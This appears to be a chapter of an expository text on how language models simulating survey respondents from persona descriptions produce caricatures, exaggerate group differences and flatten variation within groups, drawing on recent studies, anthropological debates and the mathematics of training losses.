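Lewis could check Redfield's picture by going to Tepoztlán and asking its residents about what Redfield had left out. Someone who doubts a persona's answer can ask the same model again or try a different one, but the new answer may draw on much the same text as the old one. If outsiders wrote most of that text, agreement between models is weak evidence that members of the group would recognise themselves in the answer.

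## Caricature and exaggerated group differences

People who describe a group they don't belong to tend to dwell on what sets it apart. GPT-4 showed a similar tendency in 2023, when researchers had it write forum posts about computers and electronics. The posts it wrote as "a person" kept to the subject, while those it wrote as a nonbinary person were mostly about identity and activism. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) calls such answers caricatures and introduces a way to measure them.

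### Individuation and exaggeration

Cheng and colleagues took their definition from writing about drawn caricatures. A cartoonist who gives a politician an enormous chin picks a feature by which people recognise him, then enlarges it. A drawing that distorts everything is no longer a caricature, because nobody can tell whom it shows. A simulated answer likewise has to meet two criteria:

- Individuation: the answer is distinguishable from what the model writes on the same topic without a persona.
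- Exaggeration: the answer has more of what is typical of the persona, and less about the topic, than a meaningful reply would.

The measurement has four steps:

1. The researchers generate 100 posts by the persona on the topic, such as a nonbinary person on computers. For comparison, they generate posts by "a person" on computers, and posts by a nonbinary person with no topic given.
2. They convert each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A classifier learns from 80% of the posts on computers to tell the nonbinary persona's from the plain person's, then sorts the remaining 20%. Its accuracy is the individuation score, and guessing would give 0.5.
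3. They find the words that are significantly more common in one comparison set than in the other, which gives a list of persona words and a list of topic words. Subtracting the average position of the topic words from that of the persona words gives an axis that runs from the topic to the persona.
4. They measure how closely the posts align with this axis, using a similarity *c* between −1 and 1, and rescale the result:

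$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{c_{\text{persona on topic}} - c_{\text{person on topic}}}{c_{\text{persona, no topic}} - c_{\text{person on topic}}}$$

The score is 0 if the posts are as much about the topic as anyone's would be, and 1 if they read as if nobody had mentioned a topic. If the three similarities were 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4, in the order they first appear in the formula, the score would be 0.3 divided by 0.6, or 0.5.

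Cheng and colleagues tested 15 personas in forum posts and survey interviews. The classifier distinguished almost all of them from the plain person, and in the interviews it was more than 95% accurate for every persona. This was partly because the interview answers varied so little that any two sets were easy to separate. The personas therefore differed mainly in how exaggerated they were. In the forum posts, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas were the most exaggerated. In the interviews, an 80-year-old replaced the Black persona in the top five. The "woman" and "man" personas scored low, as did "Asian", which surprised the researchers.

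Broad, uncontroversial topics produced the most caricature, with health, religion and philosophy, education, relationships and finance at the top. Exaggeration fell as the topic of health was narrowed in five stages, perhaps because a vague topic leaves a model little to write about except the persona.

These scores describe GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced, and they involve no human answers. A high score shows that GPT-4 wrote about being nonbinary when the topic was computers, but it doesn't show that nonbinary people on such a forum would write about something else. Cheng and colleagues accept that a persona may properly change an answer, since groups do disagree about some things. Showing that a model exaggerates a group therefore requires comparing its answers with those of people in the group.

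### Difference, stereotype and ideal type

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports the environmental attitudes of 248 American Democrats and 252 American Republicans on a scale from 1 to 5. Democrats averaged 4.15 and Republicans 3.73, a real group difference of 0.42. A language model that reproduced this difference would not be caricaturing either party, even though its simulated Republicans would be less pro-environment than its simulated Democrats.

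The Democrats also guessed how Republicans had answered, and their average guess was 2.16. The gap they imagined was nearly five times the real one. "Republicans don't care about the environment" is a stereotype, a generalisation about the members of a social category, and this one is badly wrong about the average Republican in the sample. (Republicans guessed 3.96 for Democrats, so they slightly underestimated how green their opponents were.)

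A stereotype is a claim about a group, whereas a caricature is a way of answering a question, and either can occur without the other. When GPT-4 wrote posts as a woman, one described how much easier a new vacuum cleaner had made her cleaning routine. Cheng and colleagues count this as a gender stereotype, yet the woman persona had low caricature scores. Conversely, suppose a simulated Republican is asked which washing machine to buy and responds by arguing for limited government. That answer is a caricature even though the trait may be accurate, since many Republicans do believe in limited government.

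In a 1904 essay on objectivity in social science, the sociologist Max Weber recommended a kind of deliberate exaggeration called the ideal type. A researcher builds an ideal type by accentuating some features of a phenomenon and joining them into a consistent picture that exists nowhere in pure form. An example would be a pure market conservative who opposes every environmental rule that limits what owners do with their property. This figure is recognisable and exaggerated, so it meets both criteria for a caricature. Weber's researcher, however, knows that the type is invented and compares real people with it to see how far they depart from it, and why. Republicans who average 3.73 depart from it a long way, which would be worth explaining. A buyer of a silicon sample may receive the pure type under the label "respondents", without the departures that real people show.

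### One trait for a whole place

Scholars debated exaggerated group differences in books decades before anyone measured them in language models. In *Orientalism* (1978), the literary scholar Edward Said argued that European scholars, novelists and officials had built up "the Orient" as Europe's opposite. Lord Cromer, who ran Egypt for Britain, wrote that Orientals generally act, speak and think in exactly the opposite way to Europeans. Said argued that such ideas persisted partly because writers relied on one another. Travellers read earlier travellers' books, saw what they had read about, and wrote books that later travellers read. Critics replied that Said treated "the West" as having a single attitude, much as Cromer had treated the East, and that he neglected German scholars, who had no empire in the region to serve. Both objections have some force, but neither affects his point about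 writers relying on one another, which matters most for language models because they are trained on text.

The anthropologist Arjun Appadurai argued in *Putting Hierarchy in Its Place* (1988) that anthropologists had let one idea stand for a whole region. For India the idea was hierarchy, largely because of Louis Dumont's *Homo Hierarchicus* (1966), which made caste the key to Indian society. In his view, anthropologists treated one feature as the essence of a place, chose a feature that made the place look as unlike the West as possible, and then used it to explain everything else there. Appadurai also traced the history of the idea of hierarchy and found that some of it came from studies of Africa and the Pacific.

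Appadurai complained that the idea of caste confined Indians to a single theme and made the rest of their lives harder to see, though he didn't deny that caste matters in India. Fact-checking won't catch this fault, because an "Indian" persona could bring caste into an answer about phone contracts without a single false sentence.

Roger Keesing, who worked for many years in the Solomon Islands, argued in *Exotic Readings of Cultural Texts* (1989) that anthropologists have a professional interest in choosing the strangest material and interpreting it in the strangest way. His earlier work on *mana* provides an example. Anthropologists had described *mana* as an invisible spiritual power that Pacific islanders believed in. Keesing argued that in many of the languages concerned the word is mainly a verb, and that a remedy or a spell "is mana" if it works. An ethnographer who made the same mistake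 with English could hear people complain of running out of luck and report that they believe luck is a physical substance.

If these three are right, the written record of a group overrepresents what makes it different, relative to what its members do all day. A model trained on that record would probably overstate how much we can infer about a person from their group.

### How much the persona decides

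In their European Social Survey experiment, Suchecki and Florès built each of their 14,000 personas from one real respondent. They could therefore test directly how well the 31 facts in a persona predict that person's answers to the 15 questions, and how well the same facts predict the model's answers.

For each question, they fitted a regression that predicts the answer from the 31 attributes, using four-fifths of the respondents at a time and testing it on the rest. The result is *R*², the share of variation that the attributes predict. A model whose answers hardly vary could get a high *R*² by having very little variation to predict, so Suchecki and Florès also put everything on a human scale, on which 1 is the total variance of people's answers to the same question:

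$$\text{explained variance} = R^2 \times \frac{\text{Var}(\text{model's answers})}{\text{Var}(\text{people's answers})}$$

| Average over 15 questions | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance the persona predicts | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance it does not predict | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total variance | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Predicted share of the source's own variance (*R*²) | 19% | 70% | 73% |

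Thirty-one facts about a European, including what the person says matters most in life, explain about a fifth of the variation in people's answers. When models are given the same facts as a persona, the facts explain more than two-thirds of the variation in their answers, which Suchecki and Florès call over-determination. On whether children should learn obedience above all, the persona produced more variation in each model's answers (1.22) than the total variation in people's answers.

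Careless answers make people look less predictable than they are. But carelessness alone could explain the whole gap between people and GPT-5-mini only if it accounted for more than three-quarters of the variation in people's answers to a typical question. Florès founded a company that offers synthetic samples, so this result, if anything, goes against his commercial interest.

The models' answers to different questions also went together too neatly. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent patterns a set of answers contains:

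$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

Each *λ* is the amount of variation along one of 15 uncorrelated directions in the data. The ratio is 15 if the answers to the 15 questions are unrelated and 1 if they all rise and fall together. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. The models could not see their earlier answers, so the most likely reason for their lower ratios is that they repeatedly drew on the same few attributes.

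Suchecki and Florès estimated how much of the predictable part of the answers each attribute accounted for. They added the attributes to the regression in many different orders and averaged how much each one improved it.

| Share of the predictable part | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 32% | 14% | 9% |
| Age, schooling, health and other circumstances | 31% | 33% | 21% |
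| Personal values | 37% | 53% | 70% |

The models gave too much weight to whichever value sounded most like the question. A persona's concern for nature accounted for 62% of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers on personal responsibility for climate change. In people's answers, it accounted for 25%, less than country did. On whether governments should reduce income differences, the value placed on equal treatment accounted for 67% in GPT-5-mini's answers and 14% in people's. The prompt may have contributed, because it always listed the values just before the question.

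Suchecki and Florès then removed attributes from 1,000 of the personas and tested them with GPT-5-mini. In a first run, they withheld only the leading attribute for each question, and the one ranked second became the best predictor on 13 of the 15 questions. In the main run, they withheld the top three. The variance the persona explained fell by about half, from 0.427 to 0.230, but this was still more than the 0.184 that the remaining 28 attributes had explained when the model was given the full persona. The answers also became more concentrated, with the most common option's share rising from 45% to 55%. Having less information about a person should make predictions of their views less certain, but nothing in GPT-5-mini's answers indicated that information was missing.

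### Why the averages can still come out right

Suchecki and Florès think the models give roughly the answer one would expect from someone with the persona's profile. They used the regression on the human data to estimate this expected answer for each profile. The models' answers correlated with it at 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini), while the real people's answers correlated with it at only 0.44. The models' answers correlated at just 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the particular person behind each persona.

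The models matched the pattern of expected answers more closely than people did, but were hardly closer to their level. The average squared distance from the expected answer was 0.81 for people, 0.83 for Gemini and 0.77 for GPT-5-mini. When Suchecki and Florès subtracted each model's average error on each question, the distance fell to 0.59 for Gemini and 0.43 for GPT-5-mini. Some of those errors were large. For example, GPT-5-mini's personas rated other people's fairness more than one standard deviation higher than the real respondents did.

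This account explains how a method can fail on individuals and succeed on groups. A person's answer consists of the expected answer for the profile, *f*(*x*), and an individual part, *u*. The model's answer is roughly the expected answer again, stretched or shrunk by a factor *g* and shifted by a constant *δ*:

$$y_{\text{person}} = f(x) + u \qquad\qquad y_{\text{model}} \approx g\,f(x) + \delta$$

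Averaging over many people with the same profile cancels their individual parts, *u*, and leaves *f*(*x*), which the model had more or less supplied from the start. Comparing two groups also cancels the shift *δ*. Suppose people with one profile average 6 on a ten-point scale, people with another average 5, and both groups are widely spread. A model that answers 7 for everyone in the first group and 6 for everyone in the second gets the difference exactly right, but it gets both averages wrong and misses the variation within each group. This cancellation may partly explain why GPT-4 predicted experimental effects so well.

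*g* averaged about 1.15 for Gemini and 0.91 for GPT-5-mini, so neither model simply enlarged all real differences. The slopes Suchecki and Florès report for each question imply that only about half of the persona-driven variation in Gemini's answers follows the human pattern, and rather less of it in GPT-5-mini's. The rest consists of differences between profiles that their regression does not show among people.

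The models sometimes understated real differences between profiles. More than half of the human respondents said they were hardly or not at all interested in politics. Gemini answered "quite interested" for 80% of the personas and GPT-5-mini for 89%, and both almost never answered "not at all". Differences between profiles on this question were only 20–30% as large as among the human respondents. GPT-5-mini also understated differences on whether people are helpful and on whether to admit immigrants of other ethnic groups. Suchecki and Florès suggest that post-training may push every persona towards the engaged, public-spirited answers that people approve of, though their experiment could not show this.

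### A measurement of essentialism

Someone who thinks in an essentialist way about a group expects people's attributes to reveal what they think. A regression can test this expectation by measuring how much of the variation in answers the attributes predict. These 31 attributes predict 19% of the variation in Europeans' answers, but 70% or more in the models' answers. The difference measures how much the models exaggerate the link between attributes and opinions, a form of essentialism that Wang and colleagues had identified through examples.

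Suchecki and Florès don't use the word "essentialism", and it fits their results only in part. Much of the over-determination came from values that the respondents had stated themselves, and inferring too much from "caring for nature is very much like me" is a different mistake from inferring too much from "Bulgarian". GPT-5-mini inferred too little from nationality, since country produced less variation in its answers (0.037) than in people's (0.060). The term fits Gemini better, because age, schooling, household and the other circumstances produced nearly four times as much variation in its answers as in people's. Strictly, though, essentialism is a belief about inner natures, and the regression shows only that the answers look as though someone held that belief.

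Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, came closer to the ordinary meaning of caricature by examining one group attribute at a time. They gave two Claude models (Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6) and two Llama models questions from the American General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. Whether Americans call themselves liberal or conservative explains about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but it explained as much as 67% in the models' answers. The models overstated the attribute's influence for nearly every combination of question and group, and the larger models did no better than the smallest. The American figures are more reliable, because Chen and colleagues sampled only about 90 respondents per question across the 63 countries of the World Values Survey, and groups that small can differ a good deal by chance.

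A company choosing which group to target with a campaign looks for the group with the most favourable answers. The models made the gaps between groups two to four times too wide, and would have led the company to the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases. On the cross-cultural questions, the models produced a false split between groups in up to 41% of cases.

### Partisan personas

Simulated Americans' answers follow party more rigidly than any other attribute. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) compared three recent models with American survey respondents, giving each persona the respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The table gives the models' figures as multiples of the human figures. Qwen and Gemma answered three surveys, and GPT-6.1-Sol answered one.

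| Multiple of the human figure | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.4 to 1.8 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Share of variance that party explains | 2.5 to 3.2 | 3.2 to 4.3 | 7.6 |
| Correlation between answers on unrelated issues | 1.6 to 2.4 | 2.0 to 3.2 | 4.6 |

The most capable model, GPT-6.1-Sol, was the worst on every measure. The comparison isn't quite fair, because it answered all of a persona's questions in one go, which may have made its answers more consistent. Still, the results show no sign that the problem goes away as models improve. For Qwen and Gemma, Bang and colleagues drew each answer at random from the model's own probabilities, so the problem didn't come from recording only the most likely option.

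They explain what is wrong with these simulated citizens by citing the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in the 1960s that most Americans have no consistent ideology. They form opinions issue by issue, and only the politically engaged hold the full set of views that goes with a party. In the simulations, nearly everyone does. Models may have learned this from people who write about politics, who are presumably more engaged than those who don't.

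*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026), an early draft, compared about 30 models with Americans' answers to 30 policy questions from 2021. Every model had a larger typical error for Republicans than for Democrats. GPT-5-mini was off by 19 points for Republicans and 11 for Democrats, and Grok 4.1 Fast by 30 and 12. Shor and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on partisan stereotypes and use the rest of the prompt much less accurately. Pew's finding that synthetic respondents exaggerate demographic differences is consistent with this, although Verasight's Senate forecasts, also from a GPT-6 model, understated those differences.

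### Ethnic personas

Multiple-choice answers can show that a model exaggerates the differences between groups, while free-text answers also show how it portrays each group. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 126 Americans to describe themselves, their average day, their hopes and their values. They then asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, all in use in early 2025, to answer the same questions under personas that matched the participants.

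People of every race wrote about much the same things, and the words that stood out in their answers were ordinary ones such as "work", "people", "time" and "family". The models' Hispanic personas wrote about heritage, roots, salsa and their *abuela* (grandmother), and their Native American personas about ancestors, elders, land and wisdom. Black personas tended to live in Atlanta and to show resilience. White personas mentioned hiking, husbands, kids and their town. Race still dominated the personas' answers when the prompt also specified age, gender, job, nationality and relationship status.

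The Hispanic personas were more flattering than what Hispanic participants wrote about themselves. A program that rates how positive a text is, on a scale from −1 to 1, gave the personas an average of 0.81 and the participants 0.48. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this benevolent bias, and it makes the stereotypes harder to notice because a check for insults would not find them. They also use the word "exoticism" for the way cultural markers make people seem colourful. The selection of details resembles the one Keesing described. Grandmothers and salsa are part of life for some Hispanic Americans, but the participants wrote about work when a researcher asked them to describe their day.

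The comparison is imperfect because every prompt stated the persona's race, while the participants answered questions about themselves without being reminded of theirs. Some of the models' extra attention to race is therefore a response to the prompt. But the prompts for White personas also named a race, so this can't explain why the models evidently made race the subject of the essay for Hispanic personas and only a detail for White ones.

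## The loss of variation within groups

Flattening occurs when the members of a simulated group are far too alike, which can happen even if the group's average answer is right and it contains no stereotypes. Anthropologists argued about the same fault in their own work in the mid-twentieth century, when many of them described whole nations as if each had a single personality.

### One pattern for a whole nation

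In June 1944, the American government asked the anthropologist Ruth Benedict to work out what the Japanese were like. She couldn't visit Japan during the war, so she interviewed Japanese people in the United States, read widely and watched Japanese films, then published the results in *The Chrysanthemum and the Sword* (1946). Anthropologists called this studying a culture at a distance. *National Character*, an encyclopedia article on the field, lists the usual sources as emigrants' memories, novels, cartoons, newspaper articles and photographs. A language model that answers as a Japanese person draws on much the same material, though it can't ask emigrants follow-up questions.

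Benedict wrote that the ideal authority for any statement in her book would be "anybody" in Japan. She thought extra informants soon add nothing new, because almost anyone can report who bows to whom. Some of the people she interviewed defended Japanese conventions and others hated everything Japanese, but they agreed on what the conventions were. She therefore had good reason to rely on a few people for the rules, but she couldn't learn from them how many Japanese resented those rules.

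Other anthropologists relied on very few people without saying so. In *Cultural Anthropology and Psychiatry* (1932), Edward Sapir complained that many general statements in ethnographies rested on a few individuals, or even one, who had to testify for the whole group. In 1950, Alfred Lindesmith and Anselm Strauss made a related complaint about national-character studies, which they accused of ignoring how much behaviour varies even in small, isolated societies. The wider culture-and-personality school lost support during the 1950s, according to the University of Alabama's *Culture and Personality*.

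Anthony Wallace began within this school but came to a different idea of culture. Urban (2016) recounts in *Anthony F. C. Wallace* that, for his doctorate, Wallace gave inkblot tests to 103 Tuscarora, members of a Native American people near Niagara Falls. Of the 70 records he used, 26 fitted the most common personality type, so the typical Tuscarora personality described only 37% of the people whose records he used.

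In *Culture and Personality*, Wallace (1961) distinguished studying how a society reproduces the same traits in each member from studying how it organises people who differ. He attacked the belief that a society will fall apart unless its members share motives. He cited Margaret Mead as an extreme case, because she had come close to treating a varied culture as a cause of illness. People can cooperate without wanting the same things. A bus driver who needs the wages and a passenger on the way to a wedding only need to know roughly what the other will do.

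If Wallace was right, the differences between members are part of the culture, and a stand-in that gives the typical answer for every member leaves them out. But Benedict was surely right that one informant is enough to learn some things about a culture. Anthropologists and people who question language models need a way to tell which things those are.

### When one informant is enough

Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, worked out a mathematical test. Suppose an ethnographer asks several people the same questions without knowing the answers. Their theory makes three assumptions:

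- Each question has one answer that is correct for the whole group.
- Informants answer independently of one another.
- Each informant knows some fixed share of the answers, called their competence (*D*), and guesses the rest.

Two informants are certain to agree when they both know the answer. Otherwise they agree only by chance, with a probability of one in *L* if there are *L* options. The probability that informants *i* and *j* agree is therefore

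$$P(\text{agree}) = D_i D_j + \frac{1 - D_i D_j}{L}$$

With three or more informants, the ethnographer can infer how much each person knows from how often each pair agrees. Suppose on a long list of true-or-false questions, Ana agrees with Luis 78% of the time and with Marta 74% of the time, while Luis and Marta agree 71% of the time. The only competences that fit are 0.8 for Ana, 0.7 for Luis and 0.6 for Marta. The ethnographer can then estimate the answers by a vote that gives more weight to people who know more.

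Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 general-knowledge questions. Competence estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with competence calculated from the correct answers, and the weighted vote got 39 of the 40 questions right. Because the method recovers what a group believes, whether or not it is true, it missed the question about the star of the film *Spartacus*, on which most of the students shared the same mistaken belief.

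The theory also provides a way to check its assumptions. If everyone draws on the same set of answers, a single statistical factor should account for most of the agreement, and every informant should score positively on it. In a Guatemalan town, 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious. The first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%, so these people clearly shared a set of beliefs. When 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold medicines, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 informants had negative scores on the first. These people did not share a view of which diseases needed which medicines, although many writers had described the hot–cold system as a shared Latin American belief.

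An ethnographer who had asked only one person about hot and cold medicines would probably have received a clear answer, with no hint that the neighbours disagreed. Likewise, a single answer from a simulated informant can't show whether people agree on a question, as they did about contagion, or disagree, as they did about hot and cold medicines.

When a group shares its answers, a few informants are enough. With an average competence of 0.7, nine people can settle at least 95% of true-or-false questions with 99% confidence. If a language model is as competent as a typical member, it is therefore reasonable to ask it about shared knowledge, such as what guests bring to a wedding. This reasoning does not extend to whether divorce is justifiable, because the theory treats anyone who departs from the shared answer as uninformed. Romney and colleagues say that "preference" data need another kind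 of model. Most questions in the World Values Survey (WVS) ask for preferences or judgments, so the theory does not justify using a language model as the single informant on a group's values.

Asking the model a hundred times doesn't help either, because repeated runs aren't independent informants. At temperature zero their answers match perfectly, so the formula would give every run a competence of 1, even if the model had no information about Guatemala.

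### Measuring the spread

Dispersion retention measures how much of a group's disagreement a simulation preserves. It is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the human answers. A value of 1 means the simulated answers vary as much as the human ones, while 0.5 means they have half the standard deviation, or a quarter of the variance.

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, calculated it for each question in each country and averaged the results. The test used 10,000 respondent–question pairs from 12 countries in the WVS. Each persona was about 60 words long. It gave the respondent's age, sex, country, religion and rough position on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, and described how trusting and socially active the person was. The six questions covered the importance of family, whether men make better political leaders, confidence in religious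 institutions and in the government, and whether homosexuality and wife-beating are ever justifiable.

Ziaei tested eleven models as released and five versions trained further on 15 other WVS questions. Ziaei could compare stages of training using Llama 3.1 70B, a base model, and the Tulu 3 models, which are the same model after successive stages of post-training.

| Stage | Exact matches | Dispersion retention | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
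|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After training on example answers (instruction tuning) | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After training on preferences | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After a final stage of rewards | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-trained model with added WVS training | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Instruction tuning removed half of the spread and improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. Later training stages restored little of that spread. Other companies' models also showed less spread than humans (0.58 for GPT-4o, 0.60 for Claude Opus 4 and 0.65 for GPT-5.4-mini). Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most spread of any post-trained model, at 0.87, but it was right only 43% of the time and about a sixth of its replies were unusable.

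The base model's answers were too spread out, at 1.22, and some of that spread must be error, since its answers were further from the real respondents' than the instruction-tuned model's were. Its prompt was also slightly different, because a base model can't take instructions in chat form. Even so, its overall distributions of answers were closer to the human ones than any other model's in the study.

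The model with added WVS training was the most accurate of the sixteen, and its results varied greatly between countries. For comparison, the last column in the table below shows Ziaei's estimate of how much spread would remain if every persona received the average answer of the real people who fit its description.

| Country | Exact matches | Dispersion retention | Spread if each persona got its average answer |
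|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 53.5% | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| United States | 53.1% | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| China | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Indonesia | 68.2% | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Ethiopia | 66.5% | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Nigeria | 60.9% | 0.11 | 0.31 |

The Nigerian personas gave nearly identical answers. Their descriptions alone should have produced nearly three times as much variation, so the answers failed to reflect differences stated in the prompt. The lack of biographical detail in the prompt can't explain this, although it limits the information available to any model.

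Britain's 0.87 averages five questions instead of six, because British interviewers did not ask about wife-beating. The model gave every persona in the other countries the same answer to that question. A sixth score of zero would have lowered Britain's average to about 0.73, in line with the other Western countries.

More generally, exaggerated differences between personas may be hiding a loss of variation within them in the Western figures. Ziaei ran the models at temperature zero, so a given persona always received the model's single most likely answer, and all of the spread came from differences between personas. In the United States, those differences should have produced a retention of about 0.41, but the model's was 0.73. Some of the excess may come from the model having to choose whole numbers. Much of it is probably over-determination, meaning that the model separates traditional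 from liberal Americans more sharply than their real answers do.

Raising the temperature did little to restore variation in the two models Ziaei tested, both of which had received preference training on WVS answers. At a temperature of 1, where the software samples from the model's unaltered probabilities, the most accurate model changed only 3.7% of its answers, and its retention rose from 0.50 to 0.51. Retention in the other model, Qwen 3.5 9B, rose from 0.62 to 0.65. Both models evidently put nearly all of their probability on one answer, so sampling added little variation.

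Ziaei also sent a random 5% of the questions to an ordinary Qwen 3.5 9B, without the WVS training, and the rest to the most accurate model. On answers set aside for this test, retention rose from 0.51 to 0.62, while accuracy fell from 58.3% to 57.0%. Nigeria's retention rose from 0.13 to 0.36. Ziaei calls the added model an "unaligned prior", but its developer had already post-trained it, so we can't tell from this experiment what mixing in a true base model would do.

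More mixing increased the spread of answers without making them more realistic. When Qwen answered half of the questions in a preliminary test, retention reached 0.98, almost exactly the human level. Yet the simulated answers would have had to move by an average of 0.70 points along the answer scale to match the human distribution, compared with 0.60 points without mixing. Qwen was often wrong, and its scattered errors increased the measured spread just as real disagreement would.

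### Why the most common answer scores well

Flattening often raises a model's accuracy. When 70% of a group favour a law, as in the earlier example, answering "favour" for everyone gets more individuals right than reproducing the split does. More generally, suppose a share *p* of the people with a given description choose each option *i*, and a model gives that option with probability *q*. The expected share of exact matches is

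$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_i p_i q_i$$

The chance that a model's answer matches that of a randomly chosen group member is an average of the shares of people who gave each answer, weighted by how often the model gives that answer. It therefore can't exceed the largest share, and a model reaches that maximum by always giving the most common answer.

Ziaei tested the accuracy of this trick. Giving everyone in all 12 countries the most common answer to each question was right 52.6% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o with its 60-word personas. Giving everyone their own country's most common answer was right 63.2% of the time and beat every model in the study, though this second rule had an advantage because Ziaei took the most common answers from the same data used to score them. In the country results, accuracy was also highest in Indonesia and Ethiopia, where the model had removed most of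 the variation. A buyer who compared only accuracy would conclude that the model represented Ethiopians better than Americans.

The question on wife-beating gives the clearest example. The most accurate model answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 personas in 11 countries and was right 79% of the time. GPT-4o also gave a single answer throughout. But Kenyans' answers averaged 3.44 on the scale from 1 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2.95. An organisation planning a campaign against domestic violence in Kenya would need to know about the people who gave other answers, but the simulation contained none of them.

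When Ziaei asked GPT-4o to state a full set of probabilities for each persona and then drew an answer from them, the spread on this question nearly matched the human spread, with a retention of 1.02. Accuracy over all six questions fell from 51.2% to 39.5%. Part of that drop is an unavoidable result of representing disagreement, but the rest is error. For example, nearly everyone agrees about the importance of family, yet GPT-4o's stated probabilities produced twice the human spread on that question.

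### Does predicting text erase minority views?

A common explanation for flattening is that a program that learns to predict the most likely words will express only the most likely opinions. Ziaei gives a mathematical version, in which a model trained with the usual loss predicts the average answer for each persona, and these averages vary less than people's answers do.

The loss is the penalty that training tries to minimise. Language models use cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to whatever actually came next. Suppose 70% of the relevant texts agree with some statement and 30% disagree. If the model gives "agree" a probability of *q*, its average penalty is

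$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

| Model's prediction (agree/disagree) | Average penalty, in nats |
|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.693 |
| 70/30 | 0.611 |
| 90/10 | 0.765 |
| 99/1 | 1.389 |

The penalty is lowest when the prediction matches the true split. Predicting 99/1 instead of 70/30 more than doubles the average penalty, because the penalty on a text expressing the minority view is 4.6 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) if the model gave it a probability of 1%, but only 1.2 if the model gave it 30%. Cross-entropy thus penalizes a model for giving the minority view too little probability.

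Ziaei's description fits a different loss, squared error, which leads a program to predict a single average. If 70% of a group agrees, with "agree" coded as 1 and "disagree" as 0, the best prediction would be 0.7 for everybody, with no spread. But language models aren't trained with squared error, so their loss doesn't explain the flattening. A user can still flatten the answers after training by setting the temperature to zero, which turns a well-learned 70/30 split into 100/0.

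A better argument for blaming the first stage of training is that the loss rewards a model for matching the proportions in its text, which can be far from the proportions in the population. Suppose 30% of a group disagree with a religious rule but write only 5% of what the group publishes about it, perhaps because they have good reasons to keep quiet. Even a model that has learned perfectly will predict dissent only 5% of the time.

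Variation within small groups is also harder to capture because models have fewer texts to learn from. If a model's training data contains only ten texts by members of a group, there is a 35% chance that none of them comes from a minority that makes up a tenth of the group. The model then has to fill the gap from texts about other people. Its answers may still show some disagreement, but this could reflect disagreement among Americans more than disagreement within the group it is supposed to represent.

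Ziaei's results are some evidence against thin data as a direct cause, because the base model's answers varied just as much for the seven non-Western countries as for the five Western ones. However, a model that knows little about Ethiopia may change its answer in response to irrelevant details of a persona, which would also look like variety. The base model's results don't show whether its answers varied because of real knowledge of Ethiopian disagreement or because of this instability.

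### What post-training does

In post-training, instruction tuning still uses cross-entropy loss, but the model now learns to match example answers that the developers approve of. If those examples show a sensible, moderate assistant, the model learns to sound like one, and it will tend to do so for every persona. This would explain why spread fell most at this stage in Ziaei's comparison, though the study didn't examine the examples.

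Training on preferences works differently, and here the mathematics really does favour uniformity. In direct preference optimisation, a common method that Ziaei also used with the WVS answers, the model sees pairs of answers and learns to make the preferred one more likely. Suppose that among people with the same description, 70% agree with a statement. In the pairs made from their answers, "agree" is then the preferred answer 70% of the time. The method has a setting *β* that controls how far the model may move from where it started, and its loss is lowest when

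$$\text{final odds} = \text{starting odds} \times \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Ziaei set *β* to 0.05, so the exponent is 20 and the odds in favour of "agree" grow by a factor of about 23 million. Training stops long before the odds grow that much, but it still pushes the model towards near-certainty, even though three in ten people disagreed. This may be why raising the temperature to 1 had so little effect.

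Even a reward meant to preserve variety can have the same effect. In another experiment, Ziaei rewarded Qwen for each answer according to how common it was among real respondents. In the 70/30 case, "agree" would earn 1 point and "disagree" 0.43, so a model that always agrees would average 1 point, more than the 0.83 it would average by reproducing the split. Qwen's retention fell from 0.73 to 0.21 under this reward, but rewarding exact matches with individual respondents left its answers almost unchanged.

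Other evidence also points to post-training, but not always to the same stage. In a 2023 study, Kirk and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback gave less varied outputs than models trained only on example answers. In Ziaei's comparison, instruction tuning halved the spread, and preference training then increased it slightly. Kirk and colleagues measured the variety of the text a model writes, whereas Ziaei measured the spread of survey answers across personas. Ziaei also tried higher temperatures only on preference-trained models, so a model trained on example answers might still have some disagreement in its probabilities that doesn't show at a temperature of zero.

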